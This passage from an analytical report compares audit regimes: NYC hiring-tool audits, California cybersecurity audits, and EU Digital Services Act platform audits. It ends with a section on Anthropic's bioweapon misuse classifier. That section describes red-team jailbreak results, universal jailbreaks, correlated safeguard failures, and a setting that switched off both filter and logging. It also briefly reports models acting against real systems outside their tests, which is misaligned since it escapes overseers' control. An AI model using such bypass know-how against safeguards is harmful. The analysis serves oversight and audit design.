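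Weak enforcement makes it safer for employers to withhold audits. But the Cornell students searched about four months after enforcement began, when employers could not yet know how lenient DCWP would be. Employers may have guessed, but the agency's later record can't by itself explain why so few had published audits by then. There is also no period of strict enforcement to compare with, so the Comptroller's findings do not show how many more audits a stricter agency would have obtained.

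The evidence shows that all three causes contribute, but not how much each does. DCWP could find out by asking a random sample of employers which tools they use, how they weigh the output and whether they have an unpublished audit. The answers would show which employers have no tool, which have arranged their hiring to stay outside the law, and which are violating it. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency is allowed to. DCWP defended its reliance on complaints by citing a lack of resources.

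### New leadership, but no visible cases

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, the two recommendations most likely to reach employers that publish nothing.

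The agency changed considerably in January 2026, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May, he reported that DCWP had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history (Levine 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed settlements and lawsuits involving delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. Gibson Dunn's April survey of the agency's new cases, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), also includes no case under that law.

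That may change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, names algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Local Law 144 depends on disclosure, on the assumption that candidates will read the ratios and employers will fear the publicity. Levine himself seems to doubt this approach. In *Remarks as Prepared* (Levine, 2026), an April speech about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, he rejected disclosure as the remedy for large imbalances of power and called for clear rules such as minimum pay.

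Other states have not copied the audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to notify employees. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires only notices. However, it lets courts consider an employer's bias tests when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test and keep the results.

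### California's audits of cybersecurity controls

Regulations under California's consumer privacy law that took effect on January 1, 2026, require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk. The regulations define that risk mostly by numerical thresholds. For example, a business is covered if its annual revenue exceeds roughly $27 million and it processes the personal data of at least 250,000 consumers or households in a year. A company can't avoid the audit by describing its decisions differently, as it can in New York.

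The auditor examines the company's controls as well as its safeguards. The regulations list what to assess where applicable, including encryption, limits on who can open an account, staff training, and the handling of security incidents. The auditor must also assess how the company enforces its own policies. The report must describe any serious gaps and the company's plan for closing them. New York City does not require an employer to produce such a plan, even if its audit finds an impact ratio of 0.60.

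Unlike New York, which requires an outside auditor, California allows an internal one. That auditor may not have helped to build or run the security programme under review, and the head of internal audit must report to an executive who is not directly responsible for the programme. The auditor must support each finding with documents, tests or interviews, and may not rely mainly on management's assurances. An executive must then certify to the state's privacy agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor.

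The first audits are due on April 1, 2028, from businesses with more than $100 million in revenue, and smaller businesses follow in 2029 and 2030. There is no evidence yet on whether the audits will improve security. The public will see less than it does in New York, because companies file only the certificate with the agency, not the report. Outsiders will be able to learn that an audit took place, but not what the auditor found, unless the agency asks for the report and acts on it.

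## Yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a much broader audit than New York City's law and, unlike California, makes companies publish the auditor's report. No other audit law now in force covers algorithmic systems in as much detail. The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. Their algorithms select the posts and adverts people see and help determine which posts are removed.

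The DSA also requires risk assessments, safeguards, controls and audits. Article 34 requires a platform to assess each year the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" safeguards against those risks. Article 41 requires a control, an independent compliance department that monitors whether the platform complies with the Act. Article 37 requires an outside auditor to check at least once a year whether the platform meets all these duties.

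### From hiring the auditor to answering the report

For example, the DSA requires a video platform to handle users' complaints about removed posts in a "timely" manner. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how an auditor must check this and every other duty.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must check that the firm is independent and competent. A firm that recently helped develop the platform's DSA controls does not qualify, but the firm that audits the platform's accounts may. The fee must not depend on the result. One firm can audit the same platform for ten years in a row, whereas Gujarat's old system allowed three.

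Before the audit begins, the platform must give the auditor a description of its controls for each duty, its past measurements, and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. A benchmark for complaints might be answering them within 72 hours. The platform must also give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and test systems, and it may not influence how the auditor works.

The auditor then estimates the three risks in the audit risk model separately for each duty and uses them to decide how much to test. She also writes down her audit criteria, her planned tests and how large an error she will tolerate.

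Next, the auditor examines the controls and their results. She might test whether the software alerts a manager once a complaint is two days old, and then draw complaints from the log to see how long they took. She must test an algorithm directly only if she has "reasonable doubts" about compliance or considers a test necessary. These tests can include collecting data automatically from the live service or trying to defeat its protections. For safeguards against systemic risks, she must also compare how the platform dealt with the risk before and after introducing the safeguard. This is close to a comparison of outcomes, which an ordinary audit leaves out.

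For each duty, the auditor reaches a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion with reasonable assurance. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A DSA audit covers the whole period since the previous audit, unlike the US opinion on financial controls. If the platform ignored complaints from January to March and then caught up, the report must still record the lapse.

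The platform has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report, and it can reject a recommendation if it explains why. No public board re-examines a sample of these audits, whereas the PCAOB does this for financial audits in the United States. Each audit must check whether the platform met its audit duties the year before, but the same firm can carry out both audits if it explains how it stayed objective.

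### The platform's definition of "timely"

Suppose the auditor samples 300 complaints and finds that the platform answered 294 within 72 hours but only 180 within 24 hours. The DSA sets neither time limit as the benchmark. If she accepts up to 5 percent late answers, the platform passes with a 72-hour benchmark, because 2 percent were late, but fails with a 24-hour benchmark, because 40 percent were late.

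In practice, the platform sets the standard for its own audit. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of the 19 reports that platforms published at the end of 2024. EY, which audited Facebook, used the text of the DSA as its audit criteria, supplemented by any definitions that Facebook's owner, Meta, had. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

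Facebook defines a timely answer as one given within 72 hours. It treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content from the seventh violation in a year, and the penalty is then a 24-hour regional block. A user could post manifestly illegal content six times a year indefinitely without reaching that limit.

Holznagel does not blame the delegated regulation for this. It requires auditors to define their criteria "on the basis of" the platform's information, but he reads this as a rule about using compatible metrics, since Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the DSA rather than with the platform's view of it. His reading makes better sense of the Act, but the regulation's introductory paragraphs support the auditors' approach. According to the European Commission, if a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor criticises them, the conclusion should be "positive with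 comments". An auditor who considers 72 hours too slow must therefore still pass the platform and can only add the criticism as a comment.

Letting platforms choose their auditors makes this problem worse. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) quotes a warning from Terzis and colleagues that platforms may pick auditors for their easy benchmarks.

By not interpreting the law, EY missed a problem that later led to a court order against Meta. Article 38 requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Facebook and Instagram had one, but campaigners objected that the setting was not saved, so users had to keep choosing it. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that a Dutch court ordered Meta to change the design in the Netherlands, and that Meta dropped its objections to the order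 on appeal.

### Duties that nobody audited

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. These included the duties on systemic risks and the protection of minors. The Commission was investigating both platforms, and EY argued that the investigators might have important evidence it had not seen.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. The firms auditing AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok followed this guidance in the first round and gave no conclusion on systemic risks.

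Holznagel sees no legal basis for these gaps. Article 37 makes no exception for duties under investigation, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Under the delegated regulation, an auditor may explain why she could not reach a conclusion. But outside signs of trouble are a reason for more testing, and a formal investigation is a strong sign. Under the industry's approach, auditors tell the public less about the duties a platform is most likely to be breaking than about its other duties.

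### How the auditors tested algorithms

Even where auditors reached conclusions, Holznagel found little direct testing. To check whether Facebook confirms that it has received a report of illegal content, EY inspected one submission and saw that an automatic receipt followed. A single test can be enough for simple software that treats every case alike, but EY did not report whether it tried different devices, accounts or kinds of content. Evaluators of an earlier German law had gone further, sending many notices and tracking how the platforms handled them.

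EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, because algorithms may be biased or fail to work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements for TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel points out that the possibility that an algorithm does not work as intended is a reason to test it. EY compared YouTube's code with its public explanation of how it recommends videos, but apparently did not assess for itself the risks the recommendations create.

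Albert notes that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. None concluded that a particular feature should have had one. An auditor can recommend a better control without saying whether its absence did any harm, which makes the finding safer to present to a client.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how the auditors of four platforms checked the same duties.

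| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show no profiled adverts to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | Reported "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors |
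| Do not target adverts using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select such data | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested a filter for banned keywords |

EY used different methods for different clients, so a positive conclusion for YouTube does not mean the same as one for Facebook. Meta's definition counts a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 as an adult. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG tended to give worse conclusions where it admitted that evidence was missing, while EY gave positive conclusions despite making unsupported claims. Four reports from two firms are too few to establish a pattern, and the confidential versions may describe tests that the public ones omit.

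The study also gives a reason not to rely on a platform's account of its own algorithm. Earlier research found that TikTok had explained 34 percent of the videos it showed to some test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues propose testing the live service with automated accounts instead. Some would pose as users aged 14 to 17 and others as users aged 18 to 25, with the same interests. Each account would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would count the adverts that match its interests. The platform would not know which accounts were tests, so it could not improve its conduct just for the audit, the way a factory in Gujarat could on the day of an announced visit.

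The researchers' pass mark needs work. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless the minors see significantly fewer matching adverts than the adults. Suppose the true shares are 20 percent for minors and 30 percent for adults. With 100 adverts per group, the standard error is about six percentage points, so the difference could be chance and the platform would fail. With 1,000 adverts per group, the standard error is about two points and the same platform would pass. A small test would therefore count against the platform, whereas it helped the provider of the CV tool. An advert for a game may also match because it appears next to a gaming video, which requires no profile of the viewer. The researchers concede that automated accounts behave unlike real users and that such studies are hard to replicate.

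### FTI's audit of X and the Commission's findings

X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI for the first round of audits, and FTI did reach conclusions on duties under investigation. FTI's report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, covers the year from 24 August 2023. According to Albert, it was the only one of the 19 audits with negative conclusions on systemic risks.

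FTI found that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommendation algorithms. X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. It treated this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider whether the policy also created risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but could not produce that assessment.

FTI's work had weaknesses too. FTI described reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", which is vaguer than the "high but not absolute" level in the regulation. It also got less evidence in some areas because X considered the information privileged.

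On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the decision, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), public the next month. The decision covers three duties that FTI had audited for much of the same period.

| Duty | FTI's conclusion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users through design (Article 25(1)) | Negative | Breach |
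| Keep a searchable public archive of adverts (Article 39) | Positive, with comments on two of three parts | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | Breach |

FTI and the Commission both faulted X on deceptive design, but for different reasons. In its summary, FTI criticises X for lacking a control, namely an established, repeatable process to find manipulative features. The Commission found an actual deception in X's sale of the blue checkmark to anonymous subscribers, because on Twitter the checkmark had signalled that the company had confirmed who was behind an account.

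Users could search the archive for only one advertiser in one member state at a time. As Fabbri explains, the software then made 100 two-second checks before it delivered a result, even an empty one. Looking up one advertiser in all 27 member states therefore took 90 minutes. The Commission bypassed the delay and got accurate results in 15 seconds each.

FTI had noticed that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user", and the Commission quoted this remark to support its own finding. But FTI treated the difficulty as something to improve, while the Commission treated it as a breach. They disagreed about what "searchable" means, so more evidence would not have settled the matter.

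FTI found the contents of the archive complete, but it could have gathered more evidence by checking whether adverts shown to users were in it. A researcher in France had done this with a random sample of 250 adverts that X showed to 151 users between September 2023 and April 2024, and found only 58 percent of them in the archive. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

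FTI also passed X on access for researchers, although X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8 percent of applications by May. The Commission found that X had turned down projects that appeared to meet the conditions, and had rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU. A high rejection rate alone is not a breach, since many applicants may not qualify.

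Fabbri observes that outsiders could in principle reproduce most of the Commission's evidence, so a lack of access can't be the main reason for FTI's mistakes. X used the audit's mistaken conclusions about the archive in its defence. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission rejected X's arguments and gave it 90 working days to fix the problems with the archive and researchers' access, and 60 to propose changes to the checkmark.

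These cases concern one platform and one auditor. Nobody can make the same comparison for the duties that EY skipped in its audit of Facebook or that KPMG skipped in its audit of TikTok.

### X changes its auditor

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the open investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, which platforms published in late November 2025, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Of the 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X could expect BDO to follow the group's guidance, which BDO did. But X may have had other reasons for the change, and EU rules in other areas require companies to change auditors periodically.

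BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties over ten months. BDO gave no conclusion on the ten that the Commission was investigating, including all three in the table above. For another 14, X reported that no relevant case had arisen, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures and not whether they worked. BDO's conclusions on the remaining 51 duties were positive or positive with comments.

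The 14 included the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is hard to believe that a platform as large as X had no such user in ten months, unless X defines "frequently" or "manifestly" very narrowly. BDO's report leaves such interpretations to X.

BDO called its overall opinion "negative", as FTI had, but for a different reason. FTI had concluded that X was breaking the law, whereas BDO would have given X a positive opinion with comments if it had not skipped the ten duties. Under the delegated regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on at least one duty, and BDO reached no such conclusion.

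Auditors were much tougher on some concrete duties. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. According to KPMG, which is one of the auditors, 43 percent of the 2024/2025 audit reports were negative on this duty. An auditor can check a sample of these replies to see whether each one arrived and what it contained, so the result depends less on the auditor's willingness to interpret the law. The high rate also suggests that auditors will fail paying clients when the evidence is clear.

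### The auditors' side

Audit firms reasonably complain that the regulation requires them to judge whether a platform's safeguards against harm to elections or public health are "effective", although neither it nor the DSA specifies how much harm is acceptable. BDO warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring compliance can lead to materially different results. It adds that identifying systemic risks depends on expert judgement and already known risks. Reasonable assurance about whether these safeguards are effective may be more than any auditor can provide.

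The argument about investigations is weaker. BDO wrote that it did not have enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria. This was a real difficulty for systemic risks, where the Commission had not yet decided the case. But the Commission had announced in July 2024 that it considered X's advert archive neither searchable nor reliable. BDO could have searched the archive and reported what it found.

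Liability probably explains much of the auditors' caution. Albert reports that they fear professional or legal trouble if their conclusions later conflict with the Commission's. That fear is reasonable, given that TÜV spent a decade in the French courts. BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone but X for its report, but a disclaimer may not hold in every court, whereas declining to give a conclusion removes the risk of giving a wrong one.

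The Commission could reduce this fear by issuing guidance that an auditor who documents her evidence and reasoning has done her job, even if the Commission later reaches the opposite conclusion. Its own regulation describes audits as one source of information among several, and FTI stated that its report did not prejudge any official proceedings. Once it has issued this guidance, the Commission could insist that auditors stop skipping duties under investigation.

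### Better criteria

The Commission could write the criteria itself for duties with a measurable result. The audits have made this easier because some of the platforms' benchmarks are now public, which Holznagel counts among the audits' few real benefits. The Commission could compare these benchmarks and set, for example, a maximum time for answering a complaint.

A single number would not work for systemic risks, but the law could instead require auditors to publish their own interpretation of each duty and explain where it differs from the platform's. Different auditors would then reach different results, as lower courts do, and Holznagel sees this as an advantage because it would help clarify what the law requires. But auditors, unlike courts, compete for the business of those they judge, so this reform would also need someone other than the platform to assign the auditors or repeat part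 of their work, as in Gujarat.

A smaller change would need neither. The Commission could amend its regulation so that a platform can no longer pass an audit by meeting a benchmark that its auditor considers too weak to satisfy the law.

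## A misuse safeguard at a frontier AI developer: testing it, controlling it, auditing it

The auditors of large platforms had most trouble with duties whose success is hard to measure. The success of a filter against biological weapons is also hard to measure, because nothing happens when it works. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one well-documented filter. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model the company released under a stricter set of protections against catastrophic misuse and theft. These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block help with the weapons the company is most concerned about. Anthropic has published its tests of the filter and, more recently, an account of how the controls around it failed.

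### What the developer has to show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recommends a five-step process in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Its guidance also covers "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective and which this report calls controls.

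Anthropic's own policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a requirement to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. The company acknowledged that stricter readings were possible but rejected them as disproportionate. Anthropic therefore wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, much as a platform does when it defines a "timely" answer to a complaint.

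*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a developer argues that its AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a fixed numerical threshold. To support this, a red team paid to attack the safeguards records how many hours its members need to get harmful requests answered. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers that much extra work would deter.

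Suppose 1,000 people a year consider making a weapon, and one in 1,000 of those who persist to the end succeeds. Without the AI assistant, the project takes 2,000 hours and ten people persist, so the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year. With an unfiltered assistant, the project takes 500 hours and 100 people persist, so the expected number is 0.10. If getting past a filter takes 1,000 hours, the project takes 1,500 hours and 20 people persist, so the expected number is 0.02. The filtered assistant then adds 0.01 attacks a year and would pass if the threshold were an increase of 0.02. If getting past the filter takes only 250 hours, the project takes 750 hours and 60 people persist, so the assistant adds 0.05 attacks a year and fails.

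The red team can measure the hours, but experts have to judge how many people would persist. Anthropic considered confident estimates of this kind infeasible and used a mostly qualitative standard instead. The final number would indeed be unreliable, but the developer has to write down its assumptions to calculate it. Those assumptions give an auditor much more to question than the phrase "significant obstacles" does. For example, she can ask what happens if twice as many people are willing to spend 1,500 hours.

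### Why known attacks do not bound unknown ones

Before the release, Anthropic applied known attack methods to 25 harmful biology questions, which produced a test set of about 10,000 examples. The filter blocked 99.7 percent of them, so about 30 got through.

The 3/*n* rule from financial auditing does not apply here, because the 10,000 attempts are not independent draws from the attacks that people will try. Suppose the test had used 100 methods 100 times each. If the 30 failures were spread thinly across the methods, no method would be much use to an attacker. If all 30 came from one method, that method would work 30 percent of the time, and someone who made four independent attempts with it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The filter would score 99.7 percent in both cases. Neither result would show how well the filter stops methods invented after the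 test.

Tests by people who try to invent new attacks provide better evidence. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the filter, 339 participants got past it for the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed at least 33 hours. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", an attack method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field.

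Anthropic pointed out that neither exercise tested the filter it deployed. The deployed classifiers are smaller, and the company wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to bypass. Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions that the whole argument needs, and one is that the tested safeguards match the deployed ones.

Anthropic also tested whether the filter could learn to stop attacks it had not seen. It split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and retrained the filter on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. This is encouraging, although the later attacks came from the same exercise as the earlier ones and may have resembled them. The retrained filter also blocked more harmless material. Its false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

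Later testers were more successful. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it had tested by the end of 2025, though some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's own figures that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Whether a red team finds a jailbreak therefore depends on the team's skill as well as the filter's strength.

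Anthropic estimated in 2025 that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak of the filter would be available on at most one day in five to ten, or roughly 36 to 73 days a year. The company's case therefore depends largely on noticing failures quickly and repairing them.

### Two layers that fail together

Because any single safeguard can fail, Anthropic uses several. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs the filter on requests and answers, and later uses slower, more powerful classifiers to search the traffic for attacks. It also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.

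How much a second layer adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses:

share that passes both layers = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous requests and fail independently, 1 percent of those requests get past both. But if the second layer misses half of the requests that the first one misses, 5 percent get past both.

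Testing each layer on its own can't show whether the layers are independent, because each blocks 90 percent either way. The developer has to test the second layer on requests that the first has missed. Twenty such requests are usually enough to tell the two cases apart, since the second layer should miss about two of them if the layers are independent and about ten if they are not.

Layers tend to fail together if the same team trained them on the same examples, or if attackers develop a method against the whole product. They also fail together if one setting turns them both off. Suppose a setting disables both layers for 2 percent of traffic, and dangerous requests are spread evenly across all traffic. Even if the layers are independent in the remaining traffic and together miss only 1 percent of dangerous requests there, about 3 percent get through overall (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01). Better classifiers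 can't bring this below 2 percent, because that requires a control that finds the setting.

### The controls around the filter

Clymer and colleagues end their argument by claiming that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the developer offers the model. Their outline includes no supporting claims for this, so a developer would have to support it with evidence from its controls.

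The first of these is approval of changes. A pharmaceutical company, for example, might want to use a model without the filter. Anthropic allows this for some customers with legitimate needs, after vetting them by hand. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, must also reconsider the safeguards before the company releases a substantially different model, puts an existing model into a new product, or offers a form of access that makes the safeguards harder to enforce. An auditor could sample the exemptions and their approvals, as with the threshold changes in the hospital.

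Monitoring shows whether the filter is still running. Suppose the filter reads 10 million requests a day and blocks 2,000. If it stops working on a platform with 1 percent of the traffic, the daily total falls to about 1,980. Nobody would notice, because the total varies by about 45 from day to day by chance. The platform's own count falls from 20 to zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The developer therefore needs a separate count for every route by which people reach a model. It can also test each route with requests that the filter should block, and compare the number of requests the models answered with the number the filter read.

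Anthropic expects to adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about an ordinary weakness, and to need weeks or months for a fundamental one. If something happens that could undermine its safety argument, the officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Clymer and colleagues also use a month as their example of a response time, and conclude that a developer that needs a month to respond must act on the level of risk it will face a month later. If the risk can double in that time, the developer has to start responding when the risk reaches half the threshold.

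Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer does not release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 commitment was weaker. The officer had to "consider" the state of the safeguards before a release, and the company described its list of possible responses to problems as examples, not commitments. An auditor would want to know whether the officer can refuse a launch and who can overrule the refusal. The best evidence of the officer's authority would be a release that the officer had delayed.

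A company can have its own auditors check these controls throughout the year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how internal auditors could cover a developer's governance as well as its models and systems. But Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

### How controls failed in 2026

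Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that between May 2025 and April 2026 the filter had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening capable of stopping someone with harmful intentions.

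The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the filter and the logging. On these platforms, the second layer therefore failed whenever the first did. For the contractors, the filter was down every day for eleven months, far more than one day in five.

In May 2025, the month the gap opened, Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models and check whether the filter and the monitoring covered each of them. It also promised to test whether its safeguards worked consistently across products. An inventory that included the contractor platforms, or a single test request sent through them, would have revealed the gap.

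After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company fixed the gap and found no misuse. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's main worry was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. That worry is justified, since the monitoring that should have caught this mistake was also off.

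In a second incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic reviewed logs of what they had asked and rated the risk as low. The safeguard failed in both incidents, but in the first the company lacked the records to find out promptly what people had done.

Other failures occurred in Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had acted against real computer systems outside the test. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar cites the company's account that the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The office also asks whether Anthropic can now confirm that there were no others. According to Mowshowitz, the company did this review only after similar trouble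 at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its monitoring to most internal use of AI agents and building controls so that employees cannot accidentally run agents with weaker protections.

Nearly all of this is public because Anthropic chose to publish it. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, was glad it disclosed so much that it could have kept private. A developer that has disclosed no such failures may have better controls, or it may have looked less carefully or published less.

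In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) described cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and wrote that it had found no malicious activity on its strongest models. Monitoring can support that claim only for the traffic it covers.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside auditor's confidence in the filter depends on how much access and time she is given. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon.

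| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Can query several versions of a model and turn filters on and off; sees a few internal documents | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Can remove all safeguards on key systems; sees full safety cases, past incidents and decision records; interviews staff | Early to mid-2026 |
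| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Sees the inner workings of every model; can examine any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Has tamper-evident records and hardware checks; several teams inspect at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay her, as in Gujarat. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant to convince even a party that expects the company to cheat.

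| Level | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its approval procedure for this release | Problems in systems she did not sample; long-running concealment |
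| AAL-3 | The auditor can see all major training runs and releases, and there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The contractor gap is a good test of the scale. An AAL-1 auditor who examined the public version of Claude in November 2025 would have found the filter running. An AAL-2 auditor would have asked about past incidents, but Anthropic did not yet know about this one, so she would have found it only if she happened to sample the contractor platforms. An AAL-3 auditor could have examined every platform and would probably have noticed the gap, unless she relied on the company's logs, which had no entries for this traffic.

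AAL-4 would have added little, because nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The gap was an ordinary mistake in a place nobody checked, and finding it depended more on having a complete list of platforms than on suspicion or expensive technology. A regulation could require even the cheapest audit to check against such a list.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some other industries would not accept AAL-1 as an audit.

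### Right about the filter, wrong about the company

An auditor can be right about everything she examines and still mislead her readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

They call the first error portfolio blindness. A developer runs many versions of its models, including internal ones and versions for particular customers. An auditor usually sees the best-known product, whose filter is likely to be the best maintained. Anyone who had generalised from the public version of Claude to all of Anthropic's traffic in 2025 would have made this error.

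In configuration drift, the audited product itself changes, as the cutoff did after the audit in the New York example. An engineer might raise the score at which the filter intervenes because students complain about blocked homework questions. The filter would then let through a larger share of dangerous requests, although the model and the published audit report stayed the same. If the auditor tests one classifier and the company deploys a smaller one, the audit fails to describe the deployed product from the start.

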